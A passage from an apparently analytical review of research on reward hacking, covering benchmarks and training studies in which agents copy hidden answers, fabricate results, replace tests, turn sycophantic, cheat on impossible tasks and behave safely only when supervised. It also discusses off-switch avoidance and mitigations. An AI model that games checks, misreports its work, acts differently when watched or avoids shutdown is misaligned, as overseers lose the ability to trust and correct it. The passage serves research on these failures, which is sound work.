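| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The average cheating rate doubled, from 4.6% to 9.2%. In percentage points, the rate rose most for models that already cheated often, but the proportional increase was larger among models that rarely cheated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose almost sixfold, while R1-Zero's rose by a factor of 1.6. Two models started at zero, and neither's increase is large enough on its own to rule out chance. But the rate rose for all 13 models, and if difficulty made no difference, the chance of them all changing in the same direction would be only about 1 in 4,000.

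Thaman concludes that safety training suppresses cheating only up to a threshold of complexity, beyond which honest solutions are no longer manageable. The rates show that good behaviour on easy tasks may not carry over to hard ones. With only two levels of difficulty, though, a threshold would look the same as a steady rise in cheating.

Harder tasks increase a tendency to take shortcuts that models already have. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero cheated more than 20 times as often as V3 on the standard tasks. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause.

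The benchmark was small, with 40 single-task instances and 35 longer chains of tasks per model, and the newest model it tested dates from November 2025. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. Each model worked on 20 real problems from three large software projects and tried each problem three times. The models rarely looked for the official solution on the easier problems, and more of them tended to look for it on the harder ones. They typically began with honest work and looked for the solution when they got stuck.

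Besides requiring more work, Thaman's hard versions also had tighter limits on time and memory, more hidden checks and more decoy files. The decoys may have given agents more chances to trigger the exploit rules, so the shortcuts weren't necessarily the same in both versions.

### Longer work and tighter limits

An agent might cheat on a hard task because the honest route is long, or because it expects to run out of time. Some of the reasoning Thaman recorded suggests the second explanation. In one data task, R1-Zero made up plausible accuracy figures instead of training a model, and its stated reason was to prioritise a valid submission "given time constraints".

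In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) varied the two causes in different games. They gave five models a folder containing a hidden solution and the game's source code, in which they had planted a bug. A program recorded each time a model read the solution or used the bug. Each game had five difficulty levels, and each model played ten games per level.

In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the researchers reduced the number of guesses from six to two without making the word harder. In the sliding-tile game 15-Puzzle, they shuffled the tiles with 50 moves instead of 5. In Tower of Hanoi, they raised the number of disks from three to seven.

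Tower of Hanoi shows how the work of solving a task honestly can grow much faster than the work of taking a shortcut. The player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, and must never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so the minimum rises from 7 moves with three disks to 127 with seven. The planted bug lets the player ignore the size rule. The player can then move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest to its destination, and stack the others on top. That takes only $2n - 1$ moves, or 5 with three disks and 13 with seven.

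For most models and games, cheating rose with each increase in difficulty. It rose both when the researchers tightened the limit in Wordle and when they made the two puzzles longer, so tighter limits probably aren't the whole explanation. The games don't fully separate the causes, because a longer puzzle also uses up more of any turn limit. In one 15-Puzzle game, a model considered exploiting the bug because it had only eight turns left. Looking through the files didn't count as a turn.

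The instructions didn't forbid opening other files, so some of the recorded hacks may have come from curiosity. But curiosity alone wouldn't explain why hacks became more common as the games got harder.

Telling models that more was at stake had little effect on how often they cheated. Roth and colleagues told some models simply to win, others that they would be rewarded or punished, and others that they would be replaced if they lost. Claude and Gemini cheated less under greater stress. Instructions to follow the rules reduced cheating in every model, but even an explicit ban on hacking didn't eliminate it. The effect of difficulty therefore seems to come more from the task itself than from pressure in the prompt.

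Data-analysis tasks also help separate the effect of effort from that of time pressure. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave agents data tables with a planted shortcut that raised their score on a public test but failed on hidden data. Across three kinds of task, judges found cheating in 70.7% of runs with 100 rows, 52.7% with 10,000 rows and 47.9% with 100,000. Larger tables take longer to process, so cheating should have risen if time pressure were the main cause. Prasad and colleagues suggest that it fell because more data makes a real pattern easier to find. However, cheating didn't fall where agents could look up a person's or device's earlier results instead of predicting new ones.

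### Results the agent can't check

Thaman also joined tasks into chains of up to seven steps, where each step used files from earlier ones. For example, an agent might identify a suspicious period in a log, extract the requests made during it, and then look up their contents. The most common exploit was to invent an intermediate file and skip the demanding work needed to produce it.

Cheating was rare in chains of one or two steps and moderately common in chains of three or four. It jumped at five steps and then levelled off. If cheating depended only on the length of the chain, it would probably have risen more evenly.

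Thaman attributes this to the fifth step being the first that agents can't check for themselves. In the first four, an agent can count records or confirm that a file has the right format. In the fifth, the scoring program tests the work on data the agent never sees. For instance, a trained model must perform well on new examples, or a program must stay within a memory limit that only the scorer measures. More careful work may still improve the result, but the agent can't tell whether it has.

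This is plausible, and Thaman found the jump in all four kinds of work, but the evidence is limited. Each model attempted five chains of each length, for a total of 65 chains per length. The average exploit rate at length five was 8.1%, or about five of the 65 chains. A more direct test would set the fourth and fifth steps as separate tasks, so that length couldn't explain the difference.

### Making shortcuts harder

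If cheating depends on how hard a shortcut is compared with honest work, designers can reduce it by making the shortcut harder. Thaman tested four protections: removing answer files from the agent's reach, randomising the names or contents of intermediate files, checking that each step had taken place, and isolating the scoring program.

| Protection | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomised intermediate files | 5.2% |
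| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| No access to answer files | 4.1% |
| Isolated, stricter scoring | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The 6.5% baseline is higher than the 4.6% average for the standard tasks, perhaps because it covers a different mix of tasks. Adding all four protections barely changed task success, which went from 83.2% to 82.8%. o3 had copied the precomputed answers in the log task, but it solved the problem honestly once the file was gone. So agents sometimes cheat on tasks they can solve, and a shortcut may be attractive just because it takes two tool calls instead of eight.

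Roth and colleagues found the same relationship in Wordle by hiding the file that contained the solution at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, they told the model where the file was, and at the hardest, they encrypted it and hid it among many other folders. The models cheated less as the file became harder to reach. Two of the five models always cheated when told the location and never did otherwise.

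Extra difficulty during training may only delay a shortcut, as it did when Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted hints. They suggest that a model hacks when the loophole is easier to find than the solution. For the same reason, Thaman expects protections to become less effective as models learn to find subtler exploits.

### Larger tasks

Larger tasks give agents more opportunities for shortcuts. *SpecBench* (2026) measured the gap between how well agents' programs scored on visible tests and on held-out ones. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines. For those over 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, which means a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

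*SpecBench* attributes the growth more to the number of parts that must work together than to the difficulty of any one part. Visible tests can cover each part and still miss many of their combinations. But program length explained only about a fifth of the variation. A gap between scores also isn't proof of cheating, because honest mistakes can produce the same gap, as Kezendirane's order-matching runs showed, and larger programs create more opportunities for such mistakes.

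*SWE-Marathon* (2026) measured how many tokens (units of text) models processed when they tried to cheat on very long software projects. Attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task, though some still took 30 to 40 steps or more. Agents had hours to look through files and tests, and 15 of the 20 audited tasks had at least one attempted exploit. None of the attempts earned any reward, so the agents may have underestimated how much work a successful exploit would take.

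### Difficulty during training

Most of this evidence comes from evaluations, where a model's behaviour doesn't affect what it learns. Wong and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty during training. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems and told it the name of the function that would test its program. If the model wrote its own function with that name, its version replaced the real tests. By passing its own tests this way, the model earned the same reward as for a correct solution.

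Researchers built three sets of 992 problems each. Before training, the model solved about 20% of the hardest set, 38% of the middle set and 49% of the easiest. They trained ten runs on each set, differing mainly in the order of the problems. Without any measures against hacking, all ten runs on the hardest set produced reward hackers, compared with six of ten on the easiest. Hacking began about 70 steps later on average on the easiest set. Models trained on the easiest set also solved about 4 percentage points more of a fixed set of test problems, even among runs that had hacked.

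Harder tasks may bring more shortcuts because GRPO calculates a rollout's advantage by comparing its reward with those of the rest of its group. If one rollout in a group of 16 replaces the tests, it always passes, and its advantage is larger when fewer of the other 15 solve the problem honestly.

| Honest solutions among the other 15 | Advantage of the hack |
|---|---|
| 0 | +3.9 |
| 3, or 20% | +1.7 |
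| 7, or 47% | +1.0 |

On a problem the model can't solve, the update reinforces only the hack, while on an easier problem it favours the hack less strongly and also reinforces seven honest solutions. *SimHack* also suggests that, in its own training runs, hacks faced less competition on difficult problems because correct rollouts were rarer.

With this mechanism, a model could try the shortcut equally often on easy and hard problems and still learn it faster from the hard ones. This may also help explain the evaluation results. A model trained on many problems where only cheating was rewarded could learn to cheat whenever it gets stuck, and then do the same in a test. Gui argues that this is how the newer coding models acquired their habit of searching for answers. That fits their behaviour, but Gui observed only the finished models, not their training.

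The easier problems might only have delayed hacking, so Wong and colleagues extended those runs from 400 to 800 steps. Hacking rates hardly changed. This makes sense if hacks and honest solutions earn equal rewards, because the more common behaviour then tends to increase its lead, and honest solutions had a larger initial lead on the easier problems.

The comparison rests on only ten runs per set, so a difference as large as 10 against 6 would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The definition of a hacking run may also exaggerate the difference. A run counted as hacking only if hacks outnumbered correct responses, and a response that replaced the tests but also solved the problem counted as correct. A model that replaced the tests every time could therefore be labeled as hacking on hard problems but not on easy ones. The difference in later problem-solving doesn't depend on this definition,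 but it is small. The experiment also used only one small model.

Wong and colleagues gave models a dense reward for the share of tests passed, but the models ended up hacking about as much as before. Such a reward might be expected to help in the same way as easier problems, because honest attempts earn something even when they fail. Early hacks did receive a smaller advantage, as expected, and hacking began slightly later, though the delay could have been chance.

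Difficulty can also make a shortcut the better choice even when it earns a lower reward. In another experiment, Qwen3-4B answered medical questions that each included the patient's suggested diagnosis, which was right half the time. An answer earned 1 point if it agreed with a doctor's reference answer, and half a point if it was wrong but agreed with the patient. The model learned sycophancy, agreeing with patients even when they were mistaken.

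Wong and colleagues call this strategy suboptimal because a correct answer scores twice as much as a wrong one that agrees with the patient. But the model answered correctly only about 25% of the time at the start. If it always agreed with the patient, it would score 1 point on half the questions and half a point on the rest, an average of 0.75. A model that ignored the suggestions would need to be right almost 75% of the time to score as much. So sycophancy scores higher than ignoring the suggestions when the questions are hard for the model.

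### Tasks with no honest solution

The extreme case is a task that no honest attempt can complete. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such tasks by changing the tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, so any program that passed had violated those instructions. In some tasks they altered one expected result, and in others they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any faulty tests.

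OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks made impossible by altering one expected result in SWE-bench, which consists of repairs to real software projects. It cheated on only 2.9% of similarly altered tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. The SWE-bench tasks involved many files and gave the model more tools, and Zhong and colleagues found that models generally cheated more when they had richer sets of tools. When the SWE-bench tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated less often, on 54% of tasks, perhaps because a program then needs a more elaborate trick to pass.

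Models cheated more often on the impossible version of a SWE-bench task when the original task was easier. Honest work fails on every impossible task, so the original difficulty can only affect how hard it is to cheat. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent may need to understand a complicated project before it can find a shortcut. The result therefore fits the idea that agents cheat more when the shortcut is easy compared with honest work, but it contradicts the simpler rule that harder tasks always bring more cheating.

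Letting models submit several times and see which tests had failed also raised their average cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. When models could stop and flag the task for a human, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Much of the cheating in the original setup may therefore have happened because models had no convenient way to give up.

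Prasad and colleagues included a task with no pattern to find, where the honest response was to report that nothing worked. Judges counted 16.3% of its runs as cheating, compared with 82.5% and 72.5% in the other two tasks. The rate was lower partly because the judges didn't count agents that had looked at the test answers but kept them out of the final solution.

When a task is impossible, a model can earn a reward in training only by cheating. Letting the model report that the task is faulty would change what it learns only if the report were also rewarded.

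## Whether more exploration lowers or raises the risk

One common explanation of reward hacking is that the agent didn't explore enough. It found a shortcut early, kept using it and never got as far as the intended behaviour. If this were generally true, designers could reduce hacking by making training longer or more varied. The explanation needs four premises:

1. The agent samples the shortcut before it samples the intended behaviour.
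2. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, so the shortcut's early lead grows.
3. The intended behaviour would earn more proxy reward than the shortcut if the agent found it.
4. A longer or wider search would find the intended behaviour before lock-in.

The sampling and gradient calculations described earlier support the first two only as tendencies. In some of the training runs in *SimHack*, a model that hacked more often before training took longer to start hacking habitually. In one set of problems, a program could earn full reward by passing only the examples printed in the task. At first, most programs that did so were ordinary failed attempts, and few had the expected outputs written into the code. Programs with written-in outputs eventually dominated training, perhaps because that method works on almost any problem.

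Whether the other two premises hold depends on the task. The reward may not favour the intended behaviour, and a wider search may find new shortcuts as well as solutions that avoid them.

### Untrained language models on the gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao argue more directly than most that the problem is a failure to explore. They turned DeepMind's gridworlds into text, so a language model receives the grid as characters and replies with a move. They first tested four models from 2025 without training them on the task. The prompt gave the grid, the agent's symbol and the four moves, but no goal or reward. Each rollout lasted at most 50 steps, half the original limit.

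In the Absent Supervisor environment, the shortest path to the goal crosses a punishment tile. A supervisor is present in half the rollouts, and the agent can see whether it is there. Crossing the tile lowers the observed reward only when the supervisor is present, but it always lowers the hidden reward. In the off-switch environment, the path to the goal crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the rollout ends. The agent can take a detour to press a button that prevents this, but its designers don't want it to. In the tomato environment, the agent should water plants but can instead tamper with its own view so that they all look watered.

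| Model (observed / hidden reward) | Absent Supervisor | Boat Race | Off-switch | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 / 0.4 | −19.0 / −14.0 | −46.6 / −45.9 | 10.7 / 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 / 13.4 | 9.4 / 12.7 | −33.4 / −17.8 | 13.3 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 / 5.4 | −19.9 / −9.1 | −8.9 / 30.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 / 12.3 | 24.1 / 48.4 | −1.6 / 41.3 | 7.8 / 3.8 |

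Çağatan and Zhao describe the gaps between observed and hidden reward as specification gaming that appears without training. That seems too strong, because the models had no information about the reward. In Absent Supervisor, the models took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there, so it seems more likely that they didn't know about the tile than that they exploited the supervisor's absence.

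Çağatan and Zhao tested this objection in Boat Race by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps. Its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, so much of the original failure came from not knowing the task. They point out that the Thinking version scored 48.4 without that instruction, but this mainly shows it was better at working out what the grid was for.

GPT-5-mini's behaviour in Boat Race was also only partly an exploit. In the rollout that Çağatan and Zhao illustrate, the model began stepping on and off one arrow tile after step 36 and continued even after detecting that it was going back and forth. But its average hidden reward of 12.7 corresponds to more than one and a half laps per rollout.

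The off-switch results contain the opposite error, a model that looked safe by accident. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the best hidden reward, 41.3, because it walked straight to the goal and ignored the button. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the freezing tile for an item to collect. When the tile froze it, the model concluded that the item "must have been picked up". It didn't know it was being switched off, so it didn't resist.

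### Training with the observed reward

Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on four of the environments. Each group contained four rollouts. Two of the environments have a hidden reward that differs from the observed one. In the other two, Island Navigation and Distributional Shift, the rewards are the same, so the agent has no loophole to exploit.

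| Environment | Observed / hidden before training | Observed / hidden after training |
|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | −36 to −24 / −29 to −23 | About 22 / 0 (7B and 14B) |
| Absent Supervisor | −63 to −47 / −63 to −50 | About 25 / 10 (7B, two of three runs); about 40 / 25 (14B) |
| Island Navigation | −8 to −2 | Still poor, except one 14B run at about 45 |
| Distributional Shift | −60 to −52 | Improved steadily at every size |

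All the models learned the back-and-forth loop in Boat Race. In Absent Supervisor, observed reward rose well above hidden reward. The 14B model's runs in these two environments stopped before fully converging because the computing budget was limited.

Training raised hidden reward by more than 20 points in Boat Race and by more than 60 in Absent Supervisor for the two larger models, although Çağatan and Zhao conclude that training fails to improve hidden reward and can make it worse. The models had wandered before, and training taught them to reach the goal or collect reward on the track. A gap opened between observed and hidden reward because observed reward rose faster.

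They think the problem was that the models were too competent at the start. A traditional agent begins by moving at random, which takes it to many parts of the grid. A language model can already read the grid and head for the nearest source of reward, so it settles on a strategy before trying the alternatives.

Finer credit assignment, one of several remedies tested, didn't help. GiGPO, which also compares individual actions that different rollouts took from the same state, gave the same results as GRPO in both environments where it was tested. Showing the model its last ten steps instead of its last two, so that it might notice its own repetition, didn't help either.

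One prompt encouraged exploration with instructions to consider unvisited areas and to question whether the obvious move was best. In Absent Supervisor, the model explored more at first and took longer to settle on a path, but once it had found the shortcut, it chose the same unsafe path as before.

Finally, they added an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more options. A small bonus made no difference, and a bonus ten times larger made the model's output incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that randomness in single tokens is the wrong kind of exploration here. To discover a lap, a model has to commit to a different route for many steps, and varying single tokens won't make it do that.

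None of these remedies increased the number of rollouts per group. A behaviour that the model produces 1% of the time appears in only about 4% of groups of four rollouts, but would appear in 47% of groups of 64. The experiments therefore don't show whether sampling more rollouts, the simplest way to widen the search, would have helped. That depends on how much reward the alternative behaviours receive.

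### Comparing the rewards

The table below gives the observed reward for each behaviour under the 50-step limit. The figures for the supervisor, box and off-switch tasks use path values from *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026).

| Environment | Intended behaviour | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, supervisor away | Walk round the tile: 41 | Cross the tile: 47 |
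| Absent Supervisor, supervisor present | Walk round the tile: 41 | Cross the tile: 17 |
| Box pushing | Push the box sideways: 43 | Push it into a corner: 45 |
| Off-switch | Ignore the button: −4 on average | Press the button: 38 |
| Boat Race | Sail laps: 25 | Step on and off one tile: 25 |
| Island Navigation | Reach the goal: about 45 | Walk into the water: slightly below 0 |

In Boat Race, looping and sailing laps can earn the same observed reward, as in the 100-step version. Çağatan and Zhao call lap-sailing the globally optimal policy and put the highest possible observed reward at about 50, but that figure applies to 100 steps. In their results, the trained models earned about 22 from the loop, while the untrained model that sailed laps earned 24.1. The small difference probably comes from wasted moves, since a perfect loop earns 25, as perfect laps do. A model that discovered laps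 would therefore have no lasting reason to prefer them, because it could gain as much by removing the wasted moves from its loop.

In Absent Supervisor, the policy with the highest observed reward walks round the tile when the supervisor is present and crosses it when the supervisor is away. Averaged over both situations, the possible policies score as follows.

| Policy | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
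|---|---|---|
| Always crosses the tile | 32 | 17 |
| Crosses only when the supervisor is away | 44 | 29 |
| Never crosses | 41 | 41 |

The 14B model scores about 40 and 25, close to the second row. A model that always crossed the tile couldn't average more than 32, so this one must have walked around it in at least about two-thirds of the supervised rollouts. The 15-point gap between its two scores matches that of a model that crosses the tile whenever the supervisor is away, since each of those crossings carries a hidden penalty of 30 and half the rollouts are unsupervised.

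Çağatan and Zhao treat the 14B model as another case of lock-in before the model finds the safe path. Its scores suggest that it had found the safe path and learned to use it mainly when watched. The scores are approximate and come from an unfinished run, but they fit the behaviour that the reward favours. More exploration could teach a model to avoid the tile under supervision, but not at other times, because avoiding it then loses 6 points.

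This also explains why the exploration prompt only delayed the unsafe behaviour. Once the model had explored and found the path that earned the most reward, it followed that path.

The off-switch environment has the largest difference in the wrong direction. An agent that ignores the button earns 42 if it gets through and −50 if the tile freezes it, an average of −4. Pressing the button guarantees 38. If training had corrected Qwen3-235B-Thinking's mistake about the tile, the reward would have pushed it towards pressing the button, which lowers the hidden score.

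Island Navigation fits the diagnosis much better. The smaller models mistook water for the goal, perhaps because entering either one ends the rollout. A model that wanders for 50 steps loses 50 points, while one that walks into the water loses only a few, so training reinforces drowning over wandering. Reaching the goal earns far more than either, and one run of the 14B model learned to reach it. This is a failure of exploration, and more varied rollouts should help. But it isn't reward hacking in the sense used here, because the observed reward is correct and drowning scores badly on it.

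Gallego's experiments show that warnings about dangerous actions can help when the reward favours the wrong path. A language model attempted each task several times and then wrote itself advice for the next round. In the box task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually pushed the box into a corner when it could learn only from the reward, earning 45 observed and 35 hidden points. When it also received a one-bit warning after each dangerous action, it typically found the safe detour, which earns 43 observed and 43 hidden points. The number of attempts was the same with and without warnings, so the improvement came from the added information.

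The Boat Race results don't support Gallego's further claim that reflecting on reward alone accelerates reward hacking. Claude's observed reward fell from 10 to −5 and its hidden reward fell too, so the reflection made it worse at the task. With only three repetitions per condition, the results are at best suggestive.

### More rollouts and different problem orders

*SimHack* tested wider sampling directly. It recorded 325 training runs of two small Qwen3 models on programming problems, with more than 19 million rollouts in total. It defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the rollouts were hacks. In most runs, the model could replace the test function with its own, as in Wong and colleagues' experiments.

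Increasing the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 32 or 64 could make hacking start earlier, which contradicts the idea that wider search gives the intended behaviour time to appear. The model earned 0.5 points for code that compiled and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the weaker check that the loophole provided. Hacks and honest solutions therefore earned the same reward, so finding an honest solution gave the model no reason to stop hacking.

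Extra rollouts can favour the hack. If a model solves a problem honestly in 20% of attempts and hacks in one attempt in 1,000, a group of 16 rollouts has a 97% chance of containing an honest solution but only a 1.6% chance of containing a hack. With 64 rollouts, the chance of a hack rises to 6.2%, while the chance of an honest solution can hardly rise further. Wider sampling mainly uncovers whichever behaviour was rare, which was the lap in Boat Race and usually the hack in *SimHack*.

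*SimHack* measures time in training steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per problem contains four times as many rollouts as a step with 16. Hacking can therefore begin at an earlier step even if the model has produced just as many rollouts. The earlier onset is still a problem for a developer who plans to train for a fixed number of steps, but it doesn't show that each rollout became more dangerous.

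The order of the problems also mattered. Developers often start with easy problems so that the model can build up its skills, but this order led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. This seems to conflict with Wong and colleagues' finding that models trained on easier problem sets hacked less.

The two results are compatible because Wong and colleagues left out the hard problems, while the easy-first order only postponed them. The model still trained on every problem, and the hard ones, where few honest solutions compete with the hacks, came close together at the end. A random order mixes easier problems into each batch. *SimHack* offers this as a possible explanation but doesn't test it separately.

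They tested whether a better order of problems could delay hacking. Running every candidate order would have taken a lot of compute, so they built a simulator that tracks how likely the model is to solve each problem, hack it or otherwise fail. They fitted it to a few real runs to learn how success on one problem changes behaviour on others. The simulator predicted when hacking would typically begin in new runs, with an average error of 11.3%, even for a larger model than the one used to fit it.

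The researchers designed several new orders by hand, chose the four that looked best in the simulator, and trained real models with them. On average, hacking began 96.6% more steps into training than with four ordinary orders. The models also produced about 4.7% more honest solutions before onset, in relative terms. The delay is useful if training can stop before hacking becomes dominant, but there is little reason to think it would last forever, since the loophole stayed open and gave the same reward.

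### Larger models and longer training

Experiments by Pan and colleagues in 2022 are an older and broader challenge to the premise that more search helps. The researchers tested nine faulty proxies, covering traffic, pandemic policy, diabetes treatment and an Atari game, and mainly varied network size, by factors of 100 to 10,000. A larger network can represent more policies, so in this sense the search covers a wider space.

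True reward fell as model size increased for five of the nine proxies, usually while proxy reward rose. For four of them, the change was sudden, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. In the traffic simulation, smaller networks let cars merge onto the motorway, and only those beyond a certain size blocked the ramps. Observing only the smaller networks would have given little warning of the blocking.

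In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions before hospitals showed signs of strain. This kept both infections and average restrictions low, which improved the proxy score. But the proxy left out the political damage done by restrictions that seem unnecessary, so the agent caused that damage by getting better at the task as the proxy defined it.

Network size and exploration are different, so Pan and colleagues also varied the length of training in the Atari game Riverraid, where the agent flies a plane along a river. The proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying. True reward rose at first, then fell as training continued, although larger networks alone had not lowered it with this type of proxy. They tested longer training only in this environment.

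In other checks, they gave the traffic agent finer control over acceleration and the pandemic agent more accurate infection data. Proxy reward hardly changed in either case, but true reward fell, though only slightly for the pandemic agent.

Greater ability didn't always do harm. Another Riverraid proxy rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints. The best way to earn the proxy reward was also good for the true reward, though a few agents found a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level.

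### Search without lock-in

Experiments on reward models show that wider search can do harm even without lock-in. A reward model is a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and developers use its score as a proxy for human judgement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied what happens when a language model is optimized too far for that score.

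Having people judge so many answers would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model took their place. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models learned from those labels. This made it possible to measure both the proxy and gold scores at every point.

One of their methods, *best-of-n*, involves no training of the language model at all. The model writes $n$ answers, and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Raising $n$ is about as pure a form of wider search as possible, because the policy never changes and so can't lock in. Gao and colleagues measured how far the selected answers depart from ordinary ones with KL divergence, which for best-of-n is

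$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the gold score follows the curve

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors overtake it. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and then falls. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, chosen here for illustration, the peak comes at about 150 answers, where the gold score has improved by 1.0. With 60,000 answers to choose from, the improvement shrinks to 0.66. The extra answers include some better ones but also more that the proxy scores too highly, and the proxy score doesn't distinguish between the two.

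Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to data for up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed that it still held at 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different formula:

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy models and more training data reduced the decline in gold score. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but didn't overoptimise more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. This differs from Pan and colleagues' traffic results, so greater capability doesn't always make a faulty proxy more dangerous. However, Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of language model.

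*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well. Penalising long answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

### Stopping early

If true reward rises and then falls, a designer could stop at the peak, but the peak is hard to find without measuring the true reward. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule that avoids any decline in true reward if the designer knows roughly how wrong the proxy is. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

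The explanation uses the same geometry as the unhackability theorem. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, a step straight along the proxy's direction raises both. But policies have limits. For example, a policy can't take an action less than 0% of the time. When training reaches such a limit, it has to turn and follow the boundary. The new direction still raises the proxy, but it may lower the true reward.

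Suppose the designer knows that the two rewards are at most an angle $\theta$ apart. If training is moving at an angle $\varphi$ from the proxy's direction, the proxy rises at $\cos\varphi$ times its fastest possible rate. The true reward's direction could be another $\theta$ away, so true reward could start to fall once $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90°. This happens when

$$\cos\varphi < \sin\theta.$$

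The designer should therefore stop when the proxy's improvement per unit of change in behaviour drops below $\sin\theta$ times its maximum. With $\theta = 30°$, this threshold is half the maximum.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards. Without it, true reward eventually declined in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That rate depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real projects. The result does show that declines can occur without any failure of exploration, because their algorithm calculated policies from a complete description of each environment and had no behaviour left to discover.

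The rule prevented every decline but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It has to protect against the worst possible true reward, so it often stops training while the actual reward is still rising. If the designer underestimates $\theta$, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as with ordinary training.

A KL penalty can work in much the same way. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it limited how far the language model moved from its starting point, but it didn't improve the gold score for a given amount of movement. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. The $\chi^2$ penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed limits optimisation more selectively. All these methods restrain the search, whereas the exploration argument implies that agents should search more.

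### Rewards for exploring

Designers can also reward an agent for exploring, but that reward becomes part of the proxy reward and can have its own loophole. The *Pokémon Red* agent that stood watching animated water exploited one such loophole. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports another in language models.

Researchers trained models on mathematics problems with GRPO and added a bonus for answers that differed from the other answers to the same problem. One version of the bonus measured differences in wording, and another counted formulas that appeared in no other answer. When every answer could earn the bonus, correct or not, responses became extremely long and accuracy on test problems collapsed. It is easier to make an answer different by rambling than to solve a hard problem. A penalty on length stopped responses from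 growing but didn't restore accuracy.

Hu and colleagues tried to rule out such distortions with potential-based shaping, using the diversity of the text so far as the potential. Their proof doesn't seem to apply here. Over a complete answer, the bonuses add up to the diversity of the finished text, discounted for its length. In the earlier shaping example, the final potential shrank toward zero or the agent returned to where it started, but here the answer ends while its potential is still high, so the model keeps a bonus that depends on what it wrote.

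Giving the bonus only for correct answers worked much better. With both measures of diversity combined, the model averaged 43.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7 for a version of GRPO that encourages exploration less directly. The advantage was larger when the model had many attempts at a problem. On one hard competition, it solved 50% of the problems within 32 attempts, 6.7 percentage points more than a method that preserves entropy.

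So exploration can help a great deal when the grader reliably recognises correct answers. If the grader has a loophole, it will count some hacks as correct, and the same bonus would reward the model for finding many different hacks.

### Deadlines and token budgets

"Short exploration" can also mean that each attempt is too short. An agent with a tight deadline or a small token budget might cheat because it can't finish the task honestly. This is plausible, but no experiment appears to have tested it by changing only the deadline or token budget during training.

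Çağatan and Zhao ran a small check on untrained models in Boat Race. Allowing Qwen3-235B-Instruct 16,000 tokens per response left its hidden reward about the same, at −10.2 instead of −9.1. Raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort from medium to high increased its hidden reward from 12.7 to 21.2. They call the two GPT-5-mini results comparable, although the second is two-thirds higher. Neither model was learning from reward, so the check provides little evidence about how a budget affects training.

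Other experiments change several things at once. The hard tasks in Thaman's benchmark had tighter limits and also needed more work. Roth and colleagues reduced the number of guesses in Wordle, which makes the game both shorter and harder to win. Their prompts about rewards and punishments had little effect.

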